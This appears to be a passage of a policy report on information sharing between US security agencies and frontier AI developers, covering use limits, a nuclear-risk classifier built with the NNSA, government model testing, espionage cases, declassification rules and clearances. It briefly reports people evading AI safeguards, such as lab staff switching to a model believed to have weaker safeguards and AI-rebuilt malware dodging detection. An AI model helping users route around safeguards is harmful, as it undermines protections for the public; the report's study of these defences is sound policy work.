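| Outside audit | Public access to records of sharing | Outside audits of large developers | Outside audits of agencies |

Limits on use are probably the easiest to agree on in principle. The ACLU letter of 2015 did not oppose all sharing. Its signatories wanted companies to make a reasonable effort to find personal information and remove it unless it was needed to counter the threat. They wanted police to use what remained only to prosecute specified cyber crimes or to prevent imminent death or serious injury.

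In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would exempt AI companies from competition law only when they share information for the "exclusive purpose" of AI security (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate has not adopted it. A company that received information would need internal controls to stop its staff from using it for anything else, and would have to prove its good faith if someone sued. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an exchange that companies were abusing. The amendment would also let developers agree to delay a model if they first notified the attorney general. But it deals with exchanges between companies, and would not stop an agency from using a developer's report for an unrelated investigation.

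Sharing is harder to separate from enforcement, because some reports will reveal that a company has broken the law. A workable rule might resemble Australia's "limited use" rule, which restrains regulators without giving the company immunity. Another option is to have a body with no intelligence role make decisions about releasing models. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration was considering an independent regulator in July, modelled on the organisation that polices US stockbrokers. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it acts under a law with a transparent and fair process "grounded in technical facts".

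Anthropic wants the same rules for every frontier developer. Agencies could apply this principle to information sharing by sending each unclassified warning to all developers at the same time and publishing the conditions for receiving classified ones. Small companies would still struggle to meet those conditions if they had to pay for secure rooms and staff with security clearances.

Most proposals for outside audits target the companies. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require audits of the largest developers twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for those that broke its rules. These audits would not tell users what an agency had done with their conversations. Paul's 2025 draft removed the exemption that keeps shared information out of public-records requests (Friedman, 2025, *Sen. Paul floats draft bill to reauthorize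 CISA 2015*). Companies would probably share less if competitors and journalists could request their reports. An independent auditor with a clearance could instead check how agencies used the information and publish totals, such as how many users' details each agency received and how often it passed them to the police, without exposing the reports.

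## Do agencies know things that developers need?

Closer exchange is worth its cost and risks only if agencies know useful things that developers cannot find out for themselves. The evidence that they do is strongest for nuclear weapons. It is more mixed for hacking and espionage, because developers have hired former intelligence officers and found a lot of hostile activity on their own.

### Nuclear weapons

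To test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a developer needs difficult questions and someone who can recognise a correct answer. Most AI engineers could not tell a workable design from a plausible but flawed one. A company could hire retired weapons scientists, but their duty of secrecy continues after they leave the government. A good set of questions and answers would also be dangerous, since anyone who stole it would have a guide to the hardest steps.

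The law is another obstacle. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about designing and making nuclear weapons from the moment anyone produces it, even if they have never seen a government document. Courts have never settled how far this applies to private citizens, but a company that wrote its own realistic answer key would take a legal risk. Anthropic cites the sensitivity of the information, not a legal ban, as the reason a private company struggles to do this work alone.

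It therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the Energy Department's national laboratories:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of secrecy that let Anthropic's staff read it.
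3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.
4. Anthropic generated several hundred artificial prompts from examples the NNSA had supplied, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
5. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the test.

Because the prompts were artificial, the NNSA could keep its classified material secret and Anthropic could keep its users' conversations private.

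In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, which implies that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts in total, so only about 80 would have been harmless. That is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in every 100 harmless conversations would still raise no false alarms in such a test almost half the time. In real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, most of its alarms could be false.

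Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged some that were only about Middle East news, but another system that reviews flagged conversations in groups classed these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The company gave no error rate for real use.

Anthropic also hasn't published a comparison with a filter made without the NNSA's list, so it is hard to say how much the list improved the filter. But the company had no obvious substitute for the last step, in which people who know how the weapons work checked the labels.

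Agencies can give this kind of help without constant contact. The physics of nuclear weapons changes slowly, so the list should stay useful for years. The models change much faster, but the NNSA could repeat its tests at each major release. Anthropic also planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could adopt it.

### Tests through CAISI

CAISI, the testing body within the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, gives developers access to a wider range of government specialists. It signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, when the government had also renegotiated the earlier agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

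Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, so evaluators can test capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. Some of the 40 evaluations covered advanced models that remained unreleased. This partly addresses Rosen and Covino's worry that agencies see only models meant for release, although NIST did not say whether the developers had planned to release these models.

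Much of the specialist knowledge comes from other agencies, through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set it up in November 2024 and chairs it. Its first members included the NSA, the Pentagon's AI office, CISA, the National Institutes of Health and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They jointly test AI models and assess risks involving nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

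Pooling this knowledge makes sense because no single office has both AI engineers and specialists in all of these fields. It also spares developers from having to find the right expert in each agency. But it is unclear how much developers learn. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" without naming any. The number of evaluations CAISI has done doesn't measure what developers learned from them, because some may have revealed a danger the developer had missed, while others may have confirmed what its staff already knew.

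The agencies' advantage is probably less uniform in biology than in nuclear weapons. Universities and companies employ most of the people who work on viruses, and they publish much of what they find. A developer can hire some of these people to test its model, but nobody it hires could tell it what a hostile state's weapons programme is currently stuck on. Knowing this would help the developer decide which questions its model should refuse.

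### Classified tests of hacking ability

Under Order 14409, classified tests of hacking ability determine whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under section 3(a) of the order, published in the Federal Register, agencies are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials can decide case by case how much to disclose. The order does not require them to tell a developer which tasks its model completed, how close the model came to the threshold or which weakness to fix first.

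The White House finished the framework for these reviews by early August, but it was still confidential a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even reveal that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comment suggests that OpenAI found some value in the review, but a chief executive who needs officials' goodwill is unlikely to criticize their process.

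The tests may inform the government more than the developers. The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the private sector knows much more about AI safety than the government, and that the reviews' real use is to give officials "a head start on what's coming".

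Developers could still learn from secret tests. The NSA might include unpublished attack methods in its tests, or copy the defences of networks it protects. If a model succeeded at these tests, the result would reveal a danger that no public test could, but the developer would need to hear enough about the result to act on it.

Britain has shown that a government can do a lot mostly in the open. Its AI Security Institute and the American security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, and the National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

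The institute also published the test's weaknesses. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. A developer can use these details to judge how seriously to take the result, but could do much less with an unexplained classified score. The agency's contribution was fairly modest, because a private firm, SpecterOps, supplied much of the expertise and could presumably do similar work for a developer directly.

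In cryptography, the developers told the NSA about their discoveries in 2026. The NSA may have made some of the same discoveries earlier and kept them secret, so it's hard to say who was ahead.

### Spies and insiders

Agencies have far more experience catching spies than AI companies do, but in a prominent recent case, OpenAI found the evidence first. On 30 September 2026, it discovered a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. It used its own AI models to work out who had put the device there, and then went to the FBI, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*.

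The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) describes more evidence from the criminal complaint. Security footage showed an OpenAI engineer near the room nearly a dozen times, though he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and it recorded him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer, a Saudi national, in October, and he pleaded not guilty in November.

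The government's main contribution came later. The Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been communicating with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). OpenAI would have struggled to learn that from its own systems. It is not publicly known whether any agency already suspected the engineer when OpenAI called. If one did, a warning might have stopped the recordings.

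Google also found its own insider, the engineer whom Gekker and colleagues cite. It identified him through an internal investigation and then went to law enforcement, according to Engadget's *A former Google engineer was arrested for allegedly stealing AI secrets*. But prosecutors said he had been uploading files for a year. He got past Google's leak-detection software by copying the contents into a notes program and converting them to PDFs. An agency watching the Chinese companies he worked with might have noticed him sooner.

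These two cases may make companies look more self-sufficient than they are. If an agency privately warned a developer about a job applicant and the developer rejected the applicant, there would be no arrest and nothing for journalists to report.

Intelligence agencies may learn of threats that a developer could hardly discover itself. For example, surveillance might show that someone close to a developer's chief executive is passing information to a foreign government. The developer would probably depend on a warning from officials, and it is less clear whether they would warn its board early enough for it to act.

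### Hiring from the agencies

Developers can also get the agencies' skills by hiring their former staff. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Ma takes these figures from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, so they depend on how Revelio classifies jobs. Most salaries were between $200,000 and $500,000.

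Some of the recruits were senior officials. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who ran cyber security at the NSA. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its staff. Anthropic has told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to do so.

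Developers are paying a lot to hire former intelligence officers, which is good evidence that they need this expertise. The hiring is also evidence that they can get much of it without a government channel. A former officer can teach an executive to recognise a suspicious new friend, or design a vetting process for researchers. These skills stay useful for years, even though former officers no longer see current intelligence.

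But hiring works better for rich companies. In The Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a former Secret Service agent says demand for people with this experience exceeds supply. Smaller developers may not be able to compete for them, and would benefit more from free government advice. Even a large security team may struggle to restrain its company's chief executive. "Security teams don't have a veto," a recruiter told Reuters. A board might take a warning about the chief executive more seriously from the FBI than from employees.

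### What developers find themselves

The companies' threat reports are the best evidence that developers don't depend on agencies for information. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse. It identified them through automated safeguards and its own investigators.

In September 2026 Anthropic described operations it had disrupted over eight months, including the one whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard. That operation targeted more than 20 organisations and used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic linked it to Russia by comparing what it saw with public reporting. Microsoft had already described the group's hotel Wi-Fi technique in July. Anthropic could therefore reach a useful conclusion from its own records and public material.

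Anthropic also learned a lot about distillation. Since February it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories with "high confidence", and it counted more than 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's campaign between May and July. The laboratories' engineers also used Claude for their own research, so Anthropic could see parts of their training methods. It saw staff at one of the laboratories, Zhipu, give up on Fable and switch to an older Claude model because they thought the older model had weaker safeguards.

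Some of what Anthropic saw would interest an intelligence agency. Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who Anthropic thought probably had ties to China's army, was analysing surveillance footage of a particular person. Another was working with data from a Russian defence agency and exposed live login details for a government database. Anthropic got by accident the kind of access an agency might have spent years trying to get. On distillation, then, developers can probably tell agencies more than agencies can tell them, except about the Chinese government's role.

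OpenAI has had similar success with influence operations. It has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. Some of the clues in the think tank case, from August 2026, were public. One article on the fake think tank's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

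OpenAI's report of 8 October shows how far a developer can investigate and where it has to stop. It describes a fake research centre in Latin America, run from Russia, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact at the second-highest of six levels because politicians in several countries had probably commented on its material. Another operation, this one Iranian, invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets.

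But OpenAI did not name the people ultimately behind either operation, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*. In internal reports, the Russian operators claimed to have spread fake recordings in Bolivia, among other things. OpenAI could not confirm all of these claims, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to suggest incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. An agency with informants or intercepted messages might know which claims were true and who had paid for the work.

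Other developers could fill some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that malicious users increasingly appeared to work with several companies' models. One Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts for videos that it seemed to be making with another company's model. That company would be a better source on those videos than the NSA.

The reports can only cover operations that the companies noticed, and they may leave out help the companies received. If an agency gave a developer a secret tip, the developer might have to present the discovery as its own. So the reports show that developers can find state operations, but not how many they miss or how often they find them without help.

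AI may also make it harder for developers to work out who is responsible for an attack. Anthropic notes that a lone criminal with a good model can now carry out attacks that once required a skilled team, so an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state was behind it. Investigators who identify attackers by their methods will have less evidence, and agencies' other sources, such as intercepted messages, will then matter more.

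### Security advice

Much of what agencies could teach developers about security is already public. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take systems off the internet if they did not need to be there, fix flaws within hours, protect administrators' accounts and test their backups. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of this was new but wrote that it had become more urgent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

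This advice was for ordinary organisations. A developer protecting model weights from a foreign state needs to do more, but RAND's five-level scale for protecting weights is also public, and the US government publishes its rules for building the secure rooms where people read classified material. A developer with enough money could follow both without speaking to an agency.

Agencies may know better than developers which of these measures fail. If a hostile intelligence service had found a way around a particular kind of lock, login system or background check, a developer would want to know before spending millions on it. Agencies would be reluctant to publish that information, but they could share it through a partnership under Memorandum 11.

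### Where the advantage lies

| Kind of information | Agencies' advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons design | Large | Secrecy and law keep it from companies |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Probably large on state programmes, smaller on the science | Much of the science is public, but intelligence on the programmes is not |
| Who directs a hostile operation | Large in some cases | Agencies can use informants and intercepted messages |
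| Employees' and executives' foreign contacts | Large in some cases | Companies see mainly what happens at work |
| A model's hacking ability | Unknown | The US tests are secret, and private experts can build good ones |
| Misuse of a developer's own model | Small | The developer has the records |
| General security practice | Small | Much of it is public, and companies can hire experts |

Developers could therefore learn the most from agencies about weapons and the people behind attacks. They can handle most everyday security and misuse problems without agencies, especially if they can afford to hire former officers and they exchange information with other developers. This is a stronger argument for a few well-chosen exchanges with agencies than for a general flow of intelligence.

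The value of the classified tests is the easiest of these unknowns to learn more about. CAISI and the NSA could publish how many of their evaluations found a danger that the developer had missed, and how many led the developer to change a model, without revealing the tests.

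## Can secret information be released in usable form and in time?

Developers most need intelligence about weapons programmes and about the people behind attacks, and agencies guard both closely. For such intelligence to help, an agency must approve its release, someone at the company must be cleared to read it, and engineers must act on it before the attack. US rules let agencies send a warning within a day, but also give them many grounds for leaving out the most useful part. Most people at AI companies also have no security clearance.

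### How a report reaches a company

The agency that produces a report, called the originator, decides how secret it is. *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires originators to choose the least restrictive markings that fit. If a report is marked "originator controlled", any agency that receives it needs the originator's permission to pass it on. For example, if the NSA gave CISA such a report about an attack on a developer, CISA would need the NSA's permission to forward it.

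The developer would instead get a sanitised version, which intelligence officers call a tearline. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires agencies to attach one to most reports about threats. If a report has no tearline, or readers need more than the tearline contains, another agency can ask the agency that produced the report (the originator) for one, explaining who will read it and why. The originator should normally answer within seven days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or critical infrastructure. The requesting agency may suggest wording, which the originator must approve. If the originator refuses the request, it must give reasons, and the requesting agency can appeal to the head of the originating agency and then to the Director of National Intelligence.

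These rules favour release more than a developer might expect. But the procedure covers requests between intelligence agencies, so a developer would have to persuade an agency to ask on its behalf, and the developer may never learn that the report exists.

Agencies may also leave whole categories of information out of a sanitised version. These include counterintelligence, material that a foreign government supplied with restrictions, and "sensitive compartmented information", a specially protected category that covers much of what agencies learn from intercepted messages. Developers often lack this kind of information. For example, a foreign service's attempt to recruit one of their employees is a counterintelligence matter, and the best evidence of who directs an attack may be an intercepted message.

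Readers of a sanitised version also learn little about how far to trust it. When agencies pass on unevaluated information about a threat to a specific American target, they must label the source's credibility with a term such as "potentially credible" or "undetermined". An executive deciding whether to shut down a service for a day would want to know more. ODNI's *ICD 208* calls for guidance on describing sources at several levels of secrecy, which could help.

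Once the originator approves the wording, an official can email the warning to anyone if it is unclassified. If it is still Secret, a cleared employee has to read it in a secure room, without a phone, and generally cannot take notes away.

US agencies have a duty to warn potential victims, but only of violence. ODNI's 2015 directive, *Duty to Warn*, requires an agency with credible and specific information about a planned killing, serious injury or kidnapping to warn the target, which can be a place of business, or whoever protects it. If an agency learned of a plan to bomb a data centre and kill its staff, it would therefore have to warn the developer, unless a warning would put sources or methods in too much danger. The directive would not require a warning about a plan to steal model weights. A later provision in the United States Code, which followed Iranian plots to kill former US officials,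 relies on the same directive and so does not cover theft either.

The leader of a RAND study argued in Defense One (2022) that it may be time to extend the duty to warn to cyberattacks, the theft of intellectual property and disinformation. The Director of National Intelligence could do this by changing the directive. Agencies could presumably still stay silent to protect a source, but a senior officer would have to make that decision and record the reason. At present an agency can fail to warn a developer about theft because nobody there thought to.

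### Clearing staff and premises

Getting a security clearance takes more than half a year on average. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2026 that applicants from defence companies waited an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret. More than half of that time passed after investigators had finished, while officials decided whether to grant the clearance. A witness from GAO, which audits the government for Congress, said the wait for Top Secret was 80% longer than the government's goal, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up*.

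Officials hope AI will speed up security clearances. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) is trying to have AI make many small decisions before a human reviews them. If this speeds up only the investigation, the average Top Secret applicant will still wait almost five months. The people who would send warnings are also waiting for clearances. CISA had about 250 prospective hires in that position in September, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

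The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) warns that security clearance rules on past drug use may disqualify or discourage applicants, especially from Silicon Valley. It recommends shorter look-back periods for drug use and more interim clearances, which let people start work before the full investigation ends.

The company needs a clearance too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, it cannot apply for itself. A government agency or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and the sponsored company must need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. Its senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider-threat programme must all have clearances. Officials also check whether foreign owners or investors have too much influence over it. The company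 needs separate approval to store classified documents, so even with a clearance it may have to send its staff elsewhere to read a report.

In 2022 DCSA took an average of 155 days to clear a company without foreign influence concerns and about 265 days to clear one with them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). A developer with large foreign investors could easily fall into the slower group. Paperwork errors add to the delay, as DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship applications, mostly because of missing or incorrect information, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

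Developers that already do classified work for the government will have gone through much of this. For others, the regulations offer some shortcuts. An agency can sponsor a limited clearance for a single "contract, agreement, or circumstance", so a partnership under Memorandum 11 might qualify. Separate rules apply to companies in a Homeland Security programme that shares secrets with critical infrastructure operators, though it is unclear whether the department would count an AI developer as such an operator.

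Citizenship is a stricter limit on clearances than time, because only US citizens can hold one. ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* summarises the executive order that sets this rule. A researcher born abroad is eligible after becoming a citizen, but not while on a work visa or permanent residence, however long they have lived in the country.

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes a narrow exception for non-citizens with rare skills that the government urgently needs. They can get access to material up to Secret for one project, and they lose it when the project ends. The company first needs an export licence or an official's written decision that it may disclose the information. This could work for a year of tests on one model, but not for a stream of warnings on different subjects. A developer may therefore have to leave the person who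 knows the relevant system best off its cleared team if that person is not a citizen.

### Acting on a secret without explaining it

Suppose a cleared member of a developer's safety team learns that a hostile weapons programme is looking for a particular industrial pump. The model's filter should now screen questions about that pump more strictly, but uncleared engineers maintain the filter. At most software companies, a second engineer reviews each change and expects a written reason for it. The cleared employee cannot give the real reason. Without one, a colleague may reject the change, or accept it and remove it months later because it blocks harmless questions from factories.

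A change that a company makes in response to secret information could also reveal the secret. Everyone who reads the code would learn from a new rule about one type of pump that someone thinks the pump matters. Changes to a network can also reveal secrets outside the company, because attackers may notice when a firm blocks an address they have only just started using.

To avoid this, the employee could tighten the filter for 20 kinds of equipment, which would hide the important one but block many more harmless questions. They could also look for public evidence that justifies the narrower change, such as an old export-control case involving the pump. Either approach could still hint at the secret. Since revealing classified information can be a crime, an employee who isn't sure what they may do has good reason to do nothing.

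It is probably better to ask the agency to release one more sentence. The engineers don't need to know about the weapons programme, only that they should treat questions about the pump as high risk. A cleared employee knows what the engineers need and could suggest the wording. An agency could then put it to the originator under the 2012 directive. The National Nuclear Security Administration's list of warning signs for Anthropic was a larger version of the same idea.

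Secret information is easier to use when it affects a decision that one person can make alone. A chief executive with a security clearance who learns that a foreign intelligence service is interested in a planned overseas office can postpone the opening without telling anyone why. Developers may therefore get more from classified briefings about strategy and staff than from classified technical details.

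### One warning in four versions

For example, US intelligence might intercept a call in which two officers in a hostile state's military intelligence service discuss malware they have hidden in an update to a program that AI engineers use to tidy their code. A report on the call could go to four groups of readers, with a different version for each.

| Readers | What the version tells them | What it leaves out |
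|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officers (Top Secret) | In a call on 2 March, a colonel told a superior that version 4.1 of the program steals login keys. The colonel's team has used it against two named US developers, will try a third this month and wants the weights of an unreleased model. | Nothing |
| Cleared company staff (Secret) | A hostile state is using version 4.1 of the program to steal login keys from US AI developers. It wants model weights, and your company may be next. | The call, the colonel, the other victims and the timing |
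| Uncleared engineers (unclassified, not for publication) | Version 4.1 of the program steals login keys. Remove it and replace all keys used since February. | The state and what it wants |
| The public | Attackers are hiding malware in updates to programming tools. Check updates before installing them. | The program's name and version |

The cleared staff know enough to take the threat seriously, but they can't ask the other victims what the attackers did next. They also can't judge the evidence, whereas someone who had read the full report might suspect that the colonel was exaggerating to impress a superior.

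The engineers can still fix the immediate problem, because they only need the program's name and version to remove it. But they would probably treat the warning as routine and might not check whether someone had already used a stolen key to reach the servers that hold the weights. A cleared manager could order that check without explaining it, so the company is best protected if it gets both versions of the warning.

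The public version is of little use. A small AI company that had installed version 4.1 would not know to remove it.

The agency's hardest decision is whether to release the program's name. If several companies removed version 4.1 on the same day, the colonel might guess that someone had listened to the call. The agency could instead ask the program's maker to inspect its recent updates. Once the maker had found the malware, it could publish the name and a fix without mentioning the call, and then even the small company would know what to do. But this would take time, during which the attackers could reach the third developer.

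### The cost of delay

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows roughly how much time matters. Suppose attackers break into one company and then attack several others, each after its own random wait, averaging 10 days from the first break-in. Suppose also that a company not yet attacked has the same chance of being attacked each day. The share of later attacks still to come after t days is then e^(-t/10), so a warning sent on day t arrives in time for that share.

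| Warning sent after | Share of later attacks it precedes |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 90% |
| 3 days | 74% |
| 7 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 5% |

If an agency took the full seven days to handle a routine request, its warning would come too late for half of the later attacks, even if it had learned of the first break-in immediately. If the company then took three days to act, the warning would help with only 37% of the later attacks.

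The result depends heavily on the attackers' speed. If the waits averaged 60 days, a warning after 30 days would still precede 61% of the later attacks. Distillation campaigns have gone on for many months, so a late warning about them can still be useful. But AI is likely to make break-ins faster, in which case even a warning after a week could come too late.

A detailed warning can also stop fewer attacks than a vague one if it takes too long to release. Suppose a vague warning stops 30% of the attacks that follow it and an exact one stops 80%. Suppose also that about 10% of the attacks happen within one day, 50% within seven days and 75% within 14. A vague warning after one day would then stop 27% of all the attacks. An exact one would stop 40% if it took seven days, but only 20% if it took 14. An agency can avoid choosing between speed and detail by sending a vague warning immediately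 and the details when the originator approves them.

### Biology

Hersman writes that cases of biological misuse are rare, and that government and industry have no established mechanism for sharing information about them. Cyberattacks, by contrast, are common and fairly predictable, and companies already have places to exchange unclassified information about them. CAISI's tests can cover biology, sometimes in classified settings, but they are designed to give a developer information about its own model, not about what a hostile state's laboratory is doing.

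Sanitised versions are also harder to write in biology. In the example of the malicious update, the agency could remove the source and keep the version number, which is much more useful to defenders than to attackers. In biology, the most useful fact for a developer may be which step a weapons programme is stuck on. Even with the source removed, that fact would tell other would-be weapon makers where to concentrate their efforts. A detailed filter could be dangerous for the same reason.

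Agencies could therefore keep the knowledge to themselves and share only the results of classified tests. But they have few real cases to learn from, so they can't easily know whether they are looking for the right questions. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Intelligence about what real weapons programmes find difficult could help developers judge how worrying such a score is.

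Building a biological weapon would probably take much longer than breaking into a company's network, so a warning that arrived a month late might still be useful. The more important deadline is often a model's release. A developer can improve the filter on a model that runs on its own servers at any time, but it can't recall weights it has published, so the agency has to warn the developer of an open-weight model before release.

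Hersman also recommends lowering the classification of information after a set time. This suits software flaws better than biology. Software flaws are mostly harmless once users have installed the fix, but a method for making a virus more dangerous could remain useful to attackers for decades.

### Earlier attempts to clear private staff

In April 2013 the FBI gave scores of bank executives and security officers one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 field offices for a classified video briefing on who was attacking their websites. One-day clearances avoid the long wait for a regular clearance and suit information that people need to hear only once. But the attacks had already lasted about seven months, and the executives couldn't repeat the details to their engineers. There is little public evidence on whether the banks defended themselves better afterwards.

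The NSA runs a service that blocks malicious internet addresses for defence contractors. It uses the NSA's own intelligence as well as commercial data, but nobody at the company has to read the intelligence. Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres, which Memorandum 11 would allow. This would help against hackers but would not improve a model's filter. It would also show the NSA which addresses a developer's staff visit, which critics of surveillance would dislike. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University studied an earlier trial, in 2011, that used NSA data to help protect contractors' networks. They found that only two of the 52 cases it detected came from data the companies did not already have.

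ODNI's *Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative (CI3)* describes the initiative's monthly briefings for infrastructure operators who already had Secret clearances. The operators went to state and local centres and joined a secure video call with intelligence analysts. Under the assumptions of the delay calculation, a monthly briefing would precede just under a third of later attacks. But speed mattered less for these briefings because they were mainly meant to explain the background to alerts that were already public, so that operators could decide which to deal with first.

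In 2025 the administration decided to close the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center, which ran the briefings. Officials told Government Executive (2025) that the center was critical for sharing cyber information, and The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Cutting Cyber Intelligence Undermines National Security* predicted that the government would at least scale back the briefings. ODNI has since archived the initiative's web page. Rosen and Covino still recommended the initiative in May 2026 as a model for sending warnings to industry. The design may be sound, but a company that spends most of a year getting clearances for its staff needs some confidence that the briefings will still exist when it finishes. Even before the cuts, MITRE's *Critical infrastructure resilience through shared operational environment* (2024) judged that sector-specific pilot schemes had made progress but were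 still too small for the threat.

The newest plan would give outside experts access to secret information instead of releasing it. Section 5(b) of Memorandum 11 gave the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, until 3 October 2026 to begin setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of people from outside government. It is not publicly known whether the reserve has any members.

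The Institute for Law & AI had recommended a reserve like the one Rosen and Covino propose, with regular joint training. It found that even the government's faster hiring methods routinely take three to six months. Pay is another obstacle, as are conflict-of-interest rules. Many AI experts own shares in their employer and might have to sell them before advising the government, which few would do for a few weeks' work. The reserve would give agencies people who understand frontier models, but they couldn't share secrets with their colleagues when they returned to their companies. They could be most useful to developers while still at the agency, by helping officials identify which sentence of a report an engineer needs.

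## Will companies share, and is voluntary exchange enough?

Companies also have secrets, and in most cases no law requires them to share these with the government. Suppose a developer discovers that criminals used its model to break into a chain of hospitals. If the developer writes to an agency, patients' lawyers may want the letter for a lawsuit, journalists may request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and a regulator may start asking about the developer's safeguards. If it tells other developers, its lawyers may worry that private talks between rivals will look like collusion. Those rivals could also use the news to win its customers. Other hospitals, which would benefit most from the report, have no say in whether the developer sends it.

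These fears predate AI. CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026) notes that in May 2000, a group that financial companies used to exchange warnings knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the US government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), GAO reported in November 2026 that experts see uncertainty over liability as a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools.

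### What CISA 2015 protects

Congress wrote CISA 2015 to remove most of these fears. It lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures, such as a firewall rule that blocks an attack, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A privacy law, for example, cannot stop them from doing so.

| Reason to stay silent | What the law does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Bars suits over the act of sharing, if the company uses an approved route | Suits over the attack itself |
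| Antitrust law | Exempts exchanges of indicators and defensive measures between companies | Agreements on prices or on delaying a model |
| Public records requests | Exempts shared indicators from federal and state disclosure laws | Anything in the report that is not an indicator or defensive measure |
| Regulators | Stops them from using shared indicators against a company's lawful activity | Their power to use indicators when they write cyber security rules |
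| Rivals | Preserves trade secrets and legal privilege | Whatever rivals can work out for themselves |
| Reputation | Very little, though Homeland Security's automated system hides the sender's name from other users | Leaks, and customers who hear of the attack |

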